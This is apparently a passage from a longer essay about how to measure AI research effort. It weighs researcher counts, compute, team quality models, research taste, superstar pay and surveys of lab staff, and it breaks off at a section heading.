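The data for such a measure are mostly private. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track, and several of them can be used in a production function. The number of researchers gives L, and the way a company divides its compute between uses gives C. The capital share, which is the part of the research budget spent on machines and other capital instead of people, helps set the weights of the two inputs. A rising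 share could indicate that machines are taking over research work.

Chan and colleagues consider these three metrics relatively easy for companies to collect. Outsiders can estimate the first two from public sources, and governments could collect compute and capital shares confidentially and publish industry totals. Records of how researchers spend their time would take more work, as would randomized trials comparing people with AI systems, but the trials could provide the missing exchange rate between agents and researchers. Chan and colleagues advise using the metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly.

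*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a second report in OpenAI's series, already covers some of this, with sections on agent use relative to labour costs and on how researchers allocate their time. But nobody can add up the figures for the field as long as each company chooses its own definitions.

### What a lab spends and what it learns

Critics object that engineering capacity measures the resources a lab uses rather than what it learns. A badly designed experiment takes as many chips as a good one. If five labs secretly run the same test, they use five times the capacity to learn one thing. A lab can also learn a great deal while using few resources of its own. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to train its own models. MiniMax benefited from research that Anthropic had paid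 for and that isn't counted in MiniMax's R&D compute.

Activity can grow much faster than results, even within one company. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the real gain in productivity is unclear. METR's central estimate, for a somewhat different period, was that Anthropic's pace of progress doubled.

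The reply is that effort is supposed to be an input. A headcount also includes people who spend years on dead ends, and Davidson's method depends on counting failed attempts. If a forecaster gave more weight to the experiments a lab learned the most from, measured effort would rise whenever progress did, and the equation linking the two would be true by definition. The forecaster could no longer use it to tell whether progress was getting harder.

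That answers the complaint about failed experiments but only part of the complaint about waste. A constant rate of waste doesn't distort measured growth, for the same reason that a constant skew doesn't. But if cheap agents lead researchers to run many more experiments of doubtful value, capacity will grow faster than useful effort. OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but such a count doesn't distinguish careful experiments from careless ones.

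Defenders of the unit can point out that they always meant to count good experiments. But choosing them takes research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, and OpenAI reports that people still make those choices. Two labs with the same budget get the same score on a measure built from salaries, chips and agent hours, even if one has much better judgement about what to try.

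## Whether the strongest or the weakest member sets a team's result

Spending figures miss the judgement of particular researchers. Putting quality weights back into the measure could capture it, depending on how people's abilities combine. A weighted sum of researcher-years assumes that an excellent researcher adds the same amount to any project. That assumption fails if a team does only as well as its weakest member, because a brilliant researcher then adds little to a mediocre group. It also fails if a team does as well as its strongest member, because the others then hardly matter.

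### Averages that lean towards the best or the worst

Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, tested these possibilities on 24 million research articles and 3.9 million American patents. (This is Benjamin Jones, who proposed the burden of knowledge as the reason for the rise of teams.) Their model of a team's result, measured in citations, is

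team result = β × [(a₁^ρ + a₂^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of members and aᵢ is the individual index of member i. The team-size factor β is 1 for someone working alone, so a person's index is the expected impact of their solo work. The rest of the formula is a generalized mean, a type of average in which ρ (rho) controls how much the high and low values count. It is the same kind of formula that combined labour and compute, applied here to team members.

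For two members with indices of 2 and 8, the formula gives the ordinary average, 5, when ρ is 1. As ρ rises, the stronger member counts for more, and the value approaches the maximum, 8. When ρ is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, 3.2, which is closer to the weaker member's index. As ρ falls further, the value approaches the minimum, 2.

Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated each person's index by following researchers across collaborations, since most work with several different people over a career and some also work alone. They then tested which average of the members' indices best predicted a team's results. The median ρ across fields was −1.49 for papers and −0.95 for patents, which means that a team's less-cited members predicted its impact better than its more-cited members did.

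Working together still had a large advantage, with a median factor β for two people of 2.05 for papers and 1.44 for patents. If a joint project takes each person as long as a solo one, two equally good scientists have about the same impact per person whether they work together or alone, while two equally good inventors have 28% less when they work together. The advantage shrank as the gap between the members' indices grew.

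### What a star adds to a pair

The individual index for papers is heavily skewed: its 95th percentile, 23.07, is more than 17 times its median, 1.32. A "star" here is a person at the 95th percentile. With the median values of ρ and β for papers, two stars together score about 47 and two median authors about 2.7. The table shows what a star and a median author would score together under different averages.

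| Type of average | ρ | Average of 1.32 and 23.07 | Pair's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | ∞ | 23.1 | 47.3 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 12.2 | 25.0 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Median estimate for papers | −1.49 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 1.3 | 2.7 |

If abilities averaged, the pair of one star and one median author would score 25. At the estimated ρ, the pair scores 4.3, not far above two median authors. Doubling the star's index would raise the pair's score by less than 1%, while doubling the median author's index would nearly double it.

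Now suppose there are two stars and two median authors to put into pairs. Two matched pairs have a total score of about 50, and two mixed pairs about 8.5. A sum of individual weights can't tell these arrangements apart, because it contains the same four people in both. (These numbers combine medians from different fields, so they illustrate the model and don't describe any actual field.)

A star's weight also depends on the partner, so a forecaster would need to know who the partner was before giving the star a single number. Replacing one star with a median author lowers the result of a pair of stars by about 43 points, but the same replacement in a mixed pair lowers it by only 1.6.

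People still differ enormously in productivity, even though a mixed team's result isn't the sum of its members' abilities. The index takes each coauthor into account, so it avoids the fault of scores that give everyone full credit for joint work. It predicted the results of papers and patents outside the sample better than existing measures did, and it more accurately identified members of the US National Academy of Sciences.

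Simple addition works if teams have a fixed size and each consists of equals. Any generalized mean of the members' indices is then the index they share, so total output is proportional to the sum of individual weights, whatever ρ is. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that people in every field tend to team up with others of similar impact, so real teams may be closer to this case than to the mixed pairs. The sum would still be misleading if researchers became more or less sorted by impact over time.

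### One faulty seal

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) offers an explanation for why the weaker member matters so much. The theory is named after the rubber seals in the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather caused one of them, the O-rings, to malfunction.

Kremer considers a product that takes n tasks to make. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that one can expect to survive that worker's task. Someone with a q of 0.95 might do the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%. Leaving out equipment, the expected output is

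output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Shockley's account of scientific publishing also multiplied the chances of clearing several hurdles, but there one person had to clear them all. Here each hurdle belongs to a different person.

With ten tasks, a team whose members all have a q of 0.95 preserves 60% of the product's value, while a team at 0.99 preserves 90%, so a small difference in individual reliability raises output by half. Hiring more people for the same task doesn't help, because two mediocre workers can't replace a good one. But a firm can double its output by doubling the number of equally skilled workers and setting up a second production line.

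The model also explains why good workers end up together. Suppose a job has two tasks, and four workers are available, two careful ones with a q of 0.9 and two careless ones with a q of 0.5. Pairing like with like produces 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 units from two jobs, while mixed pairs produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. A firm that already has careful staff gains the most from another careful worker, so it outbids its rivals. The gain from matching is only 18% here, compared with almost sixfold in the citation example, because the differences in skill are smaller and multiplying the q values lets a strong worker partly make up for a weak one.

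Using pay as a quality weight is a problem because workers' pay reflects their coworkers' skill as well as their own. In Kremer's model, workers with a q of 0.99 earn about 50% more than those at 0.95, though they are only 4% more reliable.

When tasks follow one another and workers can discard faulty items along the way, Kremer shows that the best workers belong at the end. His example is Rembrandt, who left the canvas and most of a figure to assistants and painted the face and hands himself. A mistake at that stage would have wasted everyone's earlier work. By the same logic, a frontier lab should put its most reliable engineers on the final training run, where a bug that would waste a few hours of computing in a small experiment can waste weeks.

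### Bottlenecks between research tasks

People on the same project often do different tasks, and machines do some of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) therefore applies the generalized mean to tasks instead of people. In this model, the rate of progress depends on how much of each task gets done, and ρ (θ in the paper) is negative, so the tasks that lag behind limit overall progress. A laboratory divides its budget between people and machines to maximize the rate of progress.

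Jones uses the model to estimate how much faster research would progress if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. If ρ is −1 and machines and other non-labour costs make up a third of research spending, roughly the share in official statistics for research in general, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25.

The total speedup is the product of two factors. At a ρ of −1, tasks that take a third of the budget also account for a third of what holds progress back, so removing that third raises output 1.5 times. The lab can then spend the money saved on 50% more human labour, which raises output another 1.5 times. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, and the rest still need microscopes or particle accelerators, each factor falls to 1.2 and the total speedup is 1.44.

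Having machines take over human tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely productive machines kept their current tasks and took over a quarter of the human ones, progress would be four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. A tenfold speedup requires machines to take over roughly half of what people do now, however productive the machines are.

These results depend heavily on the starting shares. Compute took at least 59% of research spending in Anthropic's 2025 figures. With that share, making compute infinitely productive would speed up progress about sixfold in the same model, instead of 2.25 times. Jones also expects large differences between fields. Nearly all the work in pure mathematics or software design is thinking, so AI could remove almost every bottleneck there, but drug development would still have to wait for experiments.

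There is less evidence for a negative ρ between tasks than between people. Jones relies partly on the estimates from papers and patents, which compare teams with different people, not different machines. The other main argument is that computers can now do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones, the economist behind Davidson's research equation, argues similarly in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that however fast a computer inverts a matrix, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

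In computing, a ρ of −1 can hold exactly. Under Amdahl's law, if one part of a program takes half the running time, making that part infinitely fast only halves the total time. The same applies to any research project whose steps must happen in sequence.

OpenAI describes its own research similarly. Researchers design improvements, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test ideas at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the successful ideas into a core training run. The company says a failure at any of these steps can "constrain the entire loop". This claim is weaker than Kremer's, because a slow step delays research without destroying what the other steps produced. It is also a description by people who do the work, not an estimate of ρ.

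One detail in the company's report does fit the idea of bottlenecks, because removing one obstacle let people work on the next. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. As coding agents learned to fix such problems, attendance fell, and one team stopped holding the sessions and began improving other systems instead.

### From small teams of authors to frontier labs

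Applying the estimates from papers directly to a company with thousands of staff would be rash, because Ahmadpoor and Jones studied teams of eight or fewer and the formula gives implausible results for much larger groups. For a lab of 900 stars and 100 median authors, treated as one team, a ρ of −1.49 gives an average index of 5.7, against 23 for the stars alone. Unless the team-size factor changed a great deal, the formula implies that the lab could quadruple its output by removing the median authors.

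Real labs avoid this by dividing the work. Someone who writes a poor data-cleaning script may spoil one experiment, but most other groups never use that script. Groups also review one another's code and test it before running it. Jones expects organizations to add such checks wherever mistakes would do serious damage, and every check makes the result less dependent on the weakest person. The formula is more plausible for a group of five working on one training method than for the company that employs them.

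Another difficulty is that people choose their partners. If the results were purely causal, a star who worked with a median author would cut a paper's expected impact from 23 to 4.3, and it is hard to see why any star would agree to that. More likely, professors give students the less ambitious projects and save the best ideas for strong colleagues, so mixed teams do badly partly because of what they work on. The bias could also run the other way, since a star may take on a little-known partner who is more promising than their record suggests. Because nobody assigned these teams at random, a manager can't tell from the results what would happen after a reshuffle.

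Citations are also a weak measure of a team's result, because a team can do well on citations and badly on another measure. *Two sides of the same coin* finds, in a regression on patents that controls for team size, year and industry, that inventions by teams with a star inventor had more technological impact but less novelty. The higher impact doesn't contradict the model, because even a ρ of −1.49 allows a star to raise a team's impact somewhat. The lower novelty suggests that the best team for producing a well-cited result may not be the best one for producing a new idea.

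Finally, the papers run only to 2005, seven years before AlexNet. The burden of knowledge persists and teams are still growing, but modern labs have much better tools for catching errors and sharing work. I expect weak links still matter, but I doubt −1.49 is the right number for a frontier lab.

### When only the best attempt counts

A lab often does not need every attempt to succeed, because it can keep the changes that help and discard the rest. When many people try ideas in parallel and the lab keeps only the best, the team's result depends on its best attempt, and a weak researcher does little harm.

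Suppose that one researcher has a 30% chance of solving a problem and another has a 3% chance. If they try separate approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 32%, barely more than the stronger researcher's chance alone. If instead the problem has two halves and each researcher must solve one, with the same chances as before, they succeed 0.9% of the time. Replacing the weaker researcher with a second strong one raises the chance of success from 32% to 51% when they try separate approaches, but raises it tenfold, from 0.9% to 9%, when both halves must be solved.

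In a parallel search, more researchers can also make up for less talent, which Kremer's model rules out on a single production line. If twelve researchers each have a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 31%, about the same as for the one strong researcher. This equivalence holds whoever else is searching, because the chances of failure multiply, and the strong researcher and the twelve reduce the overall chance of failure by about the same proportion. Individual weights can therefore be added up here, with the strong researcher given a weight of about 12.

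Enough average researchers can match the best on a problem that people either solve or don't. When results vary in size, they may never do so, as Sinatra and colleagues' model of physicists implies. Keeping only the best result also rewards people whose work is erratic. Suppose one researcher's ideas always improve a model by 1%, while another's do nothing 95% of the time and improve it by 10% otherwise. The reliable researcher has twice the average, but after 20 ideas each, that researcher's best improvement is still 1%, while the other has a 64% chance of having found a 10% improvement. A quality weight based on average output would wrongly rank the reliable researcher higher.

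A parallel search also needs attempts that differ from each other. If twelve people all try the same fashionable idea, they are about as likely to succeed as one person trying it. Someone then has to recognize the best result, and small experiments may not show which one it is.

### Which parts of AI development have weak links

In *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, Charles Jones shows how both patterns can exist in one economy. The inputs to a product depend on one another, so a problem anywhere in the chain reduces output. Finished products can easily replace one another, so the most productive industries have a disproportionate effect on total output. AI labs have a similar structure, because the steps within each experiment depend on one another and the experiments compete.

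Designing and testing new ideas is the lab work most like a parallel search. A failed idea usually wastes only the effort of testing it, and one large success can make up for many failures. Looking for flaws in a finished model is similar, because one good tester is enough to find a dangerous fault. For this kind of work, adding up team members' individual weights is a reasonable approximation.

The tools that all these experiments share, by contrast, are weak links. If every team relies on the same evaluation and it measures the wrong thing, they may all choose bad ideas. A fault in the software that runs training jobs can stop hundreds of experiments at once, however good the people who designed them. Someone who keeps these tools working may contribute far more than a list of published ideas would suggest.

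A final training run is closest to Kremer's production line. Data, code, hardware and training settings all have to work together, and a bad choice in any of them can spoil the model. But engineers save copies of the model during training and can return to an earlier one, so they usually lose days of work to a fault rather than the whole run. In data labelling, the team's result is closer to the average of its members' work. When thousands of people label examples, one person's random errors make little difference, but a mistake in the instructions they all follow can affect everyone's labels.

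Final runs take only a small share of R&D compute, so most of it goes on work that looks more like a search. But people still decide which ideas from that search to scale up for the final run. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concludes that agents still find open-ended research difficult, though it is based on a close study of only two papers. If agents let a lab test ten times as many ideas while the same few people choose among them, those people's judgement could become the weakest link.

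## Whether scarce compute makes the best researchers matter more

Coding agents have made experiments easy to write, but running a large one still takes many chips, so frontier labs can't test every idea they have. One view is that progress depends mostly on compute and that the people who use it are more or less interchangeable. The opposite view is that a lab that can run only a few large experiments depends heavily on whoever chooses them.

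### The bitter lesson

The usual historical source for the first view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have eventually far outperformed methods built on human knowledge. In chess, for example, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching an enormous number of positions, while many researchers had hoped to win by teaching programs to understand the game.

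If that pattern holds, a clever idea gives a lead of a few years, until cheaper computing lets a cruder method catch up. A forecaster would then learn little about long-run progress from adding up the talent in the field.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" compares methods rather than people. Researchers still had to recognise which methods would keep improving with more compute, and Sutton complains that most of them failed to. His argument also depends on the length of time considered. He says most researchers worked as if the available compute were constant, and grants that human knowledge would then be one of the few ways to improve performance. A lab in the middle of a project is in roughly that position, because it can't get many more chips in the next few months. So a manager comparing two labs this year has more reason to care about talent than a forecaster adding up effort since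 1956.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the current version of the dispute. About half of the improvement in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms, so smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips. Sceptics reply that finding better algorithms requires experiments, which need compute. Both claims can be true, and the remaining question is how much more some researchers learn than others from the same amount of compute.

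A recent test with AI systems instead of people suggests that the differences between researchers can be large. *Scientist World* (2026) gave several models the same research problems and the same compute budget. The compute hours they used and the number of steps they took explained almost none of the variation in their scores (0% and 2%), while separate ratings of their research quality correlated strongly with the scores (0.89). But all the models had the same compute limit, so the result doesn't show how a budget ten times as large would have affected the scores.

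### Ten experiments at a time

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) illustrates the case for the best researchers with the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at once. A star learns something useful from three of them, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help, because they learn from the same two experiments, so no number of them can replace the star, even though the star is only 50% better.

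That conclusion holds only if the very good researchers think exactly alike. If each of them learned from a random two of the ten experiments, a pair would learn from 3.6 on average (10 × (1 − 0.8²)), which is more than the star does. Real colleagues are probably between these two cases, since they read the same papers and see the same results but don't always notice the same things.

More compute could also replace the star. A very good researcher who still learns from one in five experiments would match the star's three useful experiments by running 15 instead of ten. The star is therefore worth five extra experiments. With invented prices, the same skill is worth $500,000 if an experiment costs $100,000, and $50 million if it costs $10 million.

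Scarce compute matters because it limits the share of ideas a lab can test. Suppose a lab has 100 ideas, of which ten would work. In ten experiments, a researcher who picks at random finds one good idea on average, while one with a 30% success rate finds three. In 30 experiments, the first finds three and the second finds nine. In 100 experiments, both find all ten, so skill at choosing makes no difference to the total. A bigger compute budget makes good judgement less important only if it grows faster than the supply of ideas worth testing. AI agents are now adding to that supply.

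When experiments are small, researchers already have little need to choose which ideas to test. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. A success rate of 3% was good enough because each trial took about five minutes on one chip. At the same rate, a lab that could run only ten large trials would find an average of 0.3 improvements.

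### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, a forecast of how AI will automate AI research, gives both compute and judgement a place. AI Futures (2025) counts learning from experiments as part of research taste, along with choosing directions and experiments, and measures taste by the value a researcher gets out of each experiment. The model then uses

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

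This product replaces L, the number of researchers, in the equation Davidson borrowed from Charles Jones. It amounts to engineering capacity multiplied by a quality weight for the whole company.

Throughput combines experiment compute C and coding labour L, which includes both people and agents:

throughput = [α × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns. Ten times the compute counts as only 4.5 times as much, and ten times the coding labour as 3.2 times, because people and agents working in parallel can't divide every job. The value of ρ implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, which falls between the two estimates from labs' spending.

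Taste has no such exponent, so doubling it doubles research effort. If α is one half (a value chosen for illustration), doubling compute alone raises effort by 25%, and doubling both compute and coding labour raises it by 49%. A lab would need 3.6 times the compute to match a 50% improvement in taste, compared with 1.5 times in Epoch AI's example. This is why AI Futures expects better taste to drive most of any rapid acceleration once AI has automated coding.

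Taste therefore matters a great deal in this model, but no single researcher has much effect. The modellers assume that human taste follows a lognormal distribution, with the median researcher at 1 and the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. A company's taste is the mean of its researchers' tastes, about 1.09. In a company of 1,000, replacing the best researcher with a median one would lower that mean by only 0.25%.

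One critic of the model, which averages people's taste, objected that the top 0.3% of researchers probably contribute more than their share of that average because they set the direction for everyone else. One of the modellers replied that the team had meant to replace the mean with another way of combining taste but had run out of time. They added that a more accurate version would have to track how much compute each person or AI system controls.

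That suggestion would change the results considerably. If the researcher with a taste of 3.7 chose how to use half of the company's compute, the average taste, weighted by compute, would be about 2.4 instead of 1.09. If that researcher chose every experiment, it would be 3.7. The same person could therefore matter a great deal in one lab and very little in another, depending on how each lab allocates its compute.

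METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not separate research taste from software engineering. Its model can estimate when AI will automate research, but not how fast progress would be afterwards, when AI systems might have far better taste than people.

### Where the factor of three comes from

AI Futures admits that many of the model's values are intuitive guesses. The estimated gap in taste between researchers rests on small surveys. For *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version.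 Experiment selection alone accounted for a factor of 3.25, which leaves about 1.9 for other skills if the factors multiply.

A later survey of 12 people tested whether taste is lognormally distributed, which would mean that each step up the bell curve multiplies it by the same factor. The answers fitted that assumption well. The gain per step from the 90th percentile to the top was 1.01 times the gain per step from the median to the top if the respondents had a group of 1,000 researchers in mind, or 0.95 times if they were thinking of 100. The modellers advise taking these results with "a huge grain of salt".

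Neither survey measured anyone's taste, and people who work at a lab may overrate the importance of its stars. The eight friends also compared only companies where everyone is equally good, so their answers can't show how much one star adds to an ordinary group.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that raising all researchers from today's mixed abilities to the level of the best would speed up research 2.5-fold. They also guess, from informal polls, that a frontier lab with a tenth of its compute would progress 40% as fast. Multiplying the two gives 1, so on these rough guesses a lab could lose 90% of its compute without slowing down if all its researchers became as good as its best one.

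Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that if a researcher chooses experiments that are twice as valuable, progress doubles even though no step gets faster. This is their answer to people who expect bottlenecks between research tasks to limit the value of talent.

However, they think a large number of people (or AI agents) could partly make up for worse taste. In a scenario where compute is the bottleneck, they estimate that 30 times as many workers would make research about three times as fast, which is nearly the 3.25-fold gain from better experiment selection. The extra workers could check each design for mistakes, stop failing runs early and think longer about the results.

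### Apples that only some researchers can reach

Extra workers help less if they keep finding the same things. Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples from a tree, where each apple is an improvement that someone could discover. If x is the amount of human effort and r is the rate at which people find apples, the share left on the tree is

apples remaining = e^(−r × x)

Suppose a researcher can pick half of the apples left on a tree in a year. If the tree has 100 apples, one researcher picks 50, a second equally able one adds 25, and a third adds 12 or 13. Epoch AI notes that this could limit the pay of star researchers too, because another star adds little to a lab that already has many.

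Diminishing returns of this kind don't give the best researchers extra weight, though. As in other parallel searches, researchers' quality weights can still be added together, so someone who works at twice the rate counts as two ordinary researchers. Cunningham and Shetty also show that the model can fit Jones's research equation. If the level of technology rises in the right way as apples become scarce, each 1% increase in total human effort still brings the same percentage improvement.

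Quality becomes irreplaceable when some workers can reach apples that others can't. In the full model, people can reach the whole tree but AI agents can reach only the lower part, a share λ of the apples:

apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples. Agents may pick the low apples faster and more cheaply than people, but once those are gone, extra agents find nothing. They conclude that one agent can be as good as one person even though two agents are not as good as two people.

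They assume that every person can reach every apple. If people differ in reach as well, the same reasoning applies to star researchers. Suppose ordinary researchers can reach 70 of the 100 apples, and in a year each picks half of the reachable apples that remain. One researcher picks 35, two pick about 52, and any number together can pick at most 70. A star who works no faster but can reach the whole tree picks 50 in the first year and 75 by the end of the second.

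A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible suggests that reach matters, though less neatly than in the theoretical model. Between May 2024 and early 2026, entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. One of the deepest contributions was Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's numbers during training. It came from original mathematical research, saved 21% of the training time, and has since spread to much larger models. Two improvements made with AI systems saved only about 1% each. But difficulty was a poor guide to value, since upgrading a standard software package saved 8%, as much as an architectural idea that required real insight.

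The apple-picking model leaves out scarce compute and assumes that people search independently. If researchers agree on who tries what, they overlap less and extra researchers are worth more. Scarce compute makes extra researchers worth less, because they can't discover anything until there are chips to run their experiments.

### What high pay measures

A forecaster might try to avoid these difficulties by weighting researchers by their pay, since labs know more about their researchers than outsiders do and bid against each other to hire them. Epoch AI's rough figures for annual pay are $50,000 for a postdoc (a junior researcher with a recent doctorate), about $1 million for a typical researcher at a frontier lab, and more than $30 million for a star researcher. By this measure, one star counts as much as 30 typical researchers at the lab or 600 postdocs.

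A ratio of 30 between colleagues is hard to reconcile with the lab employees' estimate of about six. In Shockley's laboratories in the 1950s, by contrast, pay varied much less than output. If pay once understated differences in ability and now exaggerates them, weighting researchers by pay will show growth in research effort that never happened. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers on $1 million and ten stars whose pay rises from $3 million to $30 million. Its effort, measured in $1 million researchers, rises 26%, from 1,030 to 1,300, although the same people are doing the same work.

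The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how small differences in ability can lead to large differences in pay. This superstar effect requires that one person's work reach a very large market and that customers can't make up for lower quality with greater quantity. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, but few people remember who came second. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, compared with only 1.4 times for truck drivers, who serve one customer at a time.

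Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both conditions, because an improvement to a model reaches all its users at once and a lab short of compute can't replace good judgement with more staff. As their market grows, AI companies can pay more for the same small difference in skill. If a star researcher's choices bring in 1% more revenue than the next-best candidate's, that advantage is worth $2 million a year to a company with $200 million in revenue and $200 million a year to one with $20 billion.

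Other things raise the pay of top researchers. Many know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, so part of their pay reflects what their last employer spent on compute. Some manage large teams. Labs that think they are in a race may pay huge sums for a slightly better chance of winning, which could explain the $100 million packages that Meta allegedly offered to researchers at OpenAI. Epoch AI compares this with financial traders who spend heavily to trade a fraction of a second faster, with almost no benefit to society. Labs may also misjudge how good their recruits are.

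Kokotajlo and Lifland cite high pay as one reason to believe that top researchers are much better than their colleagues. The superstar effect weakens that argument, because we would expect high pay even if the stars were only slightly better. High pay is still some evidence of a difference, since labs wouldn't pay so much for people they thought anyone could replace.

### What Meta's leaders say about small teams

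Meta has publicly favored small research groups with plenty of compute. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had identified talent and compute as the company's two main shortcomings, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. In the summer of 2025, The Stack reported, Zuckerberg told investors that frontier research needs "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head" and promised new recruits "unparalleled compute". Keeping a group small gives each researcher more compute, since 50 people sharing a supply of chips have ten times as many each as 500 would.

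Fortune (2025) reported that one of these groups, TBD Lab, had about 50 members. Zuckerberg compared it to a boat on which everyone has to contribute, and said that one person who doesn't does far more damage there than in most other parts of Meta. By January 2026 he was emphasizing the strongest member instead. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) quotes him as saying that "a single, very talented person" could now complete projects that used to need big teams. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, added that output per engineer had risen by 30% since the start of 2025, and by 80% over the past year among the heaviest users of AI tools.

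These are the views of interested parties. Zuckerberg was defending very large pay packages to investors. He was also trying to attract recruits, and said on the January call that Meta wanted talented people to see it as the place where they could have the greatest impact. Li's figures suggest that AI tools are widening the gap between engineers, but more output per engineer does not necessarily mean faster research. A team of 50 also depends on many other people at Meta who run its data centres and software, so the team's headcount understates the labour behind its results.

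### Do experienced researchers agree on what is good?

If pay is unreliable, the remaining option is to ask other researchers who has good taste. That works only if they agree about what good research looks like. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested for Anthropic whether ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience agreed. Four of them scored each of 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

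Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in only 53% of cases, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where that researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that experienced researchers would match the preferred answer on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, using only other researchers who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the pairs.

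The 77% figure therefore applies to clear cases. Some disagreements came from carelessness, such as misreading a proposal (17%), but more came from different expectations about what would work (23%) or different views on how to balance importance, novelty and feasibility (21%). Experts who disagree about these things will also disagree about which colleagues have the best taste.

Low agreement doesn't prove that nobody has any taste. Two judges who are each right 62% of the time, independently of each other, will agree on only 53% of pairs (0.62² + 0.38²). A majority vote of 25 such judges would be right about 90% of the time. The proposals also came from the same AI system, which may have made them unusually hard to tell apart. Since nobody carried out the research, a judge with better taste than everyone else would have scored badly for disagreeing with them.

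Testing people on results avoids that last problem. *TasteVal* (2026) gave 24 researchers and 20 AI models eight research problems with the same budgets, and separated the choice of experiments from the coding. With 40 hours of computing on one chip, the best model, Opus 5.5, did better than the human experts. For problems of this size, labs may soon be able to buy good experimental judgement by the hour.

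*TasteVal* gives everyone the problem in advance, though, so it doesn't test skill at deciding what to work on. *TASTE* comes closer to testing that skill, and the best model matched its preferred answer only 60% of the time. A forecaster who wanted to weight people by their choice of research problems would have to rely on the same kind of judgement, and the ten safety researchers rarely agreed in theirs until they had discussed the cases and set aside the doubtful ones.

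## How much the choice of unit changes the measured growth of AI effort

In a hypothetical field, the number of researchers grows from 10,000 to 40,000 in ten years. The newcomers are on average half as productive as the original researchers. Teams grow from three members to six. The same 12 labs employ everyone throughout, and their compute grows 1,000-fold. The table shows how much effort grows by each measure. Capacity combines labour and compute in equal shares.

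| Measure | Start | End | Growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4× | 15% |
| Researchers weighted by quality | 10,000 | 25,000 | 2.5× | 10% |
| Teams | 3,333 | 6,667 | 2× | 7% |
| Labs | 12 | 12 | 1× | 0% |
| Capacity, elasticity of 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 8× | 23% |
| Capacity, elasticity of 1 | 1 | 63 | 63× | 51% |
| Compute alone | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000× | 100% |

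The weighted total grows only 2.5 times while the headcount quadruples, because the average weight falls from 1 to 0.625 (4 × 0.625 = 2.5). If the average had stayed at 1, the total would also have quadrupled, even if individual researchers differed widely in productivity. If the newcomers had been twice as productive as the veterans, the total would have risen sevenfold. If newcomers had also replaced all the veterans, at the original weights, the 40,000 people would have supplied only 20,000 units, and effort would have doubled.

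Teams got bigger, so their number only doubled while headcount grew more. Weighting each team by its size raised to the power of 0.8 or 1.2, as earlier, gives growth of 3.5 or 4.6 times, close to the growth in headcount. Any sensible way of counting people gives growth of between about 2 and 7 times. Once compute is included, the answer depends mostly on how easily compute replaces labour, and uncertainty about that leaves a range of 8 to 63 times even with perfect data on both inputs.

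### Staff and compute at two frontier labs

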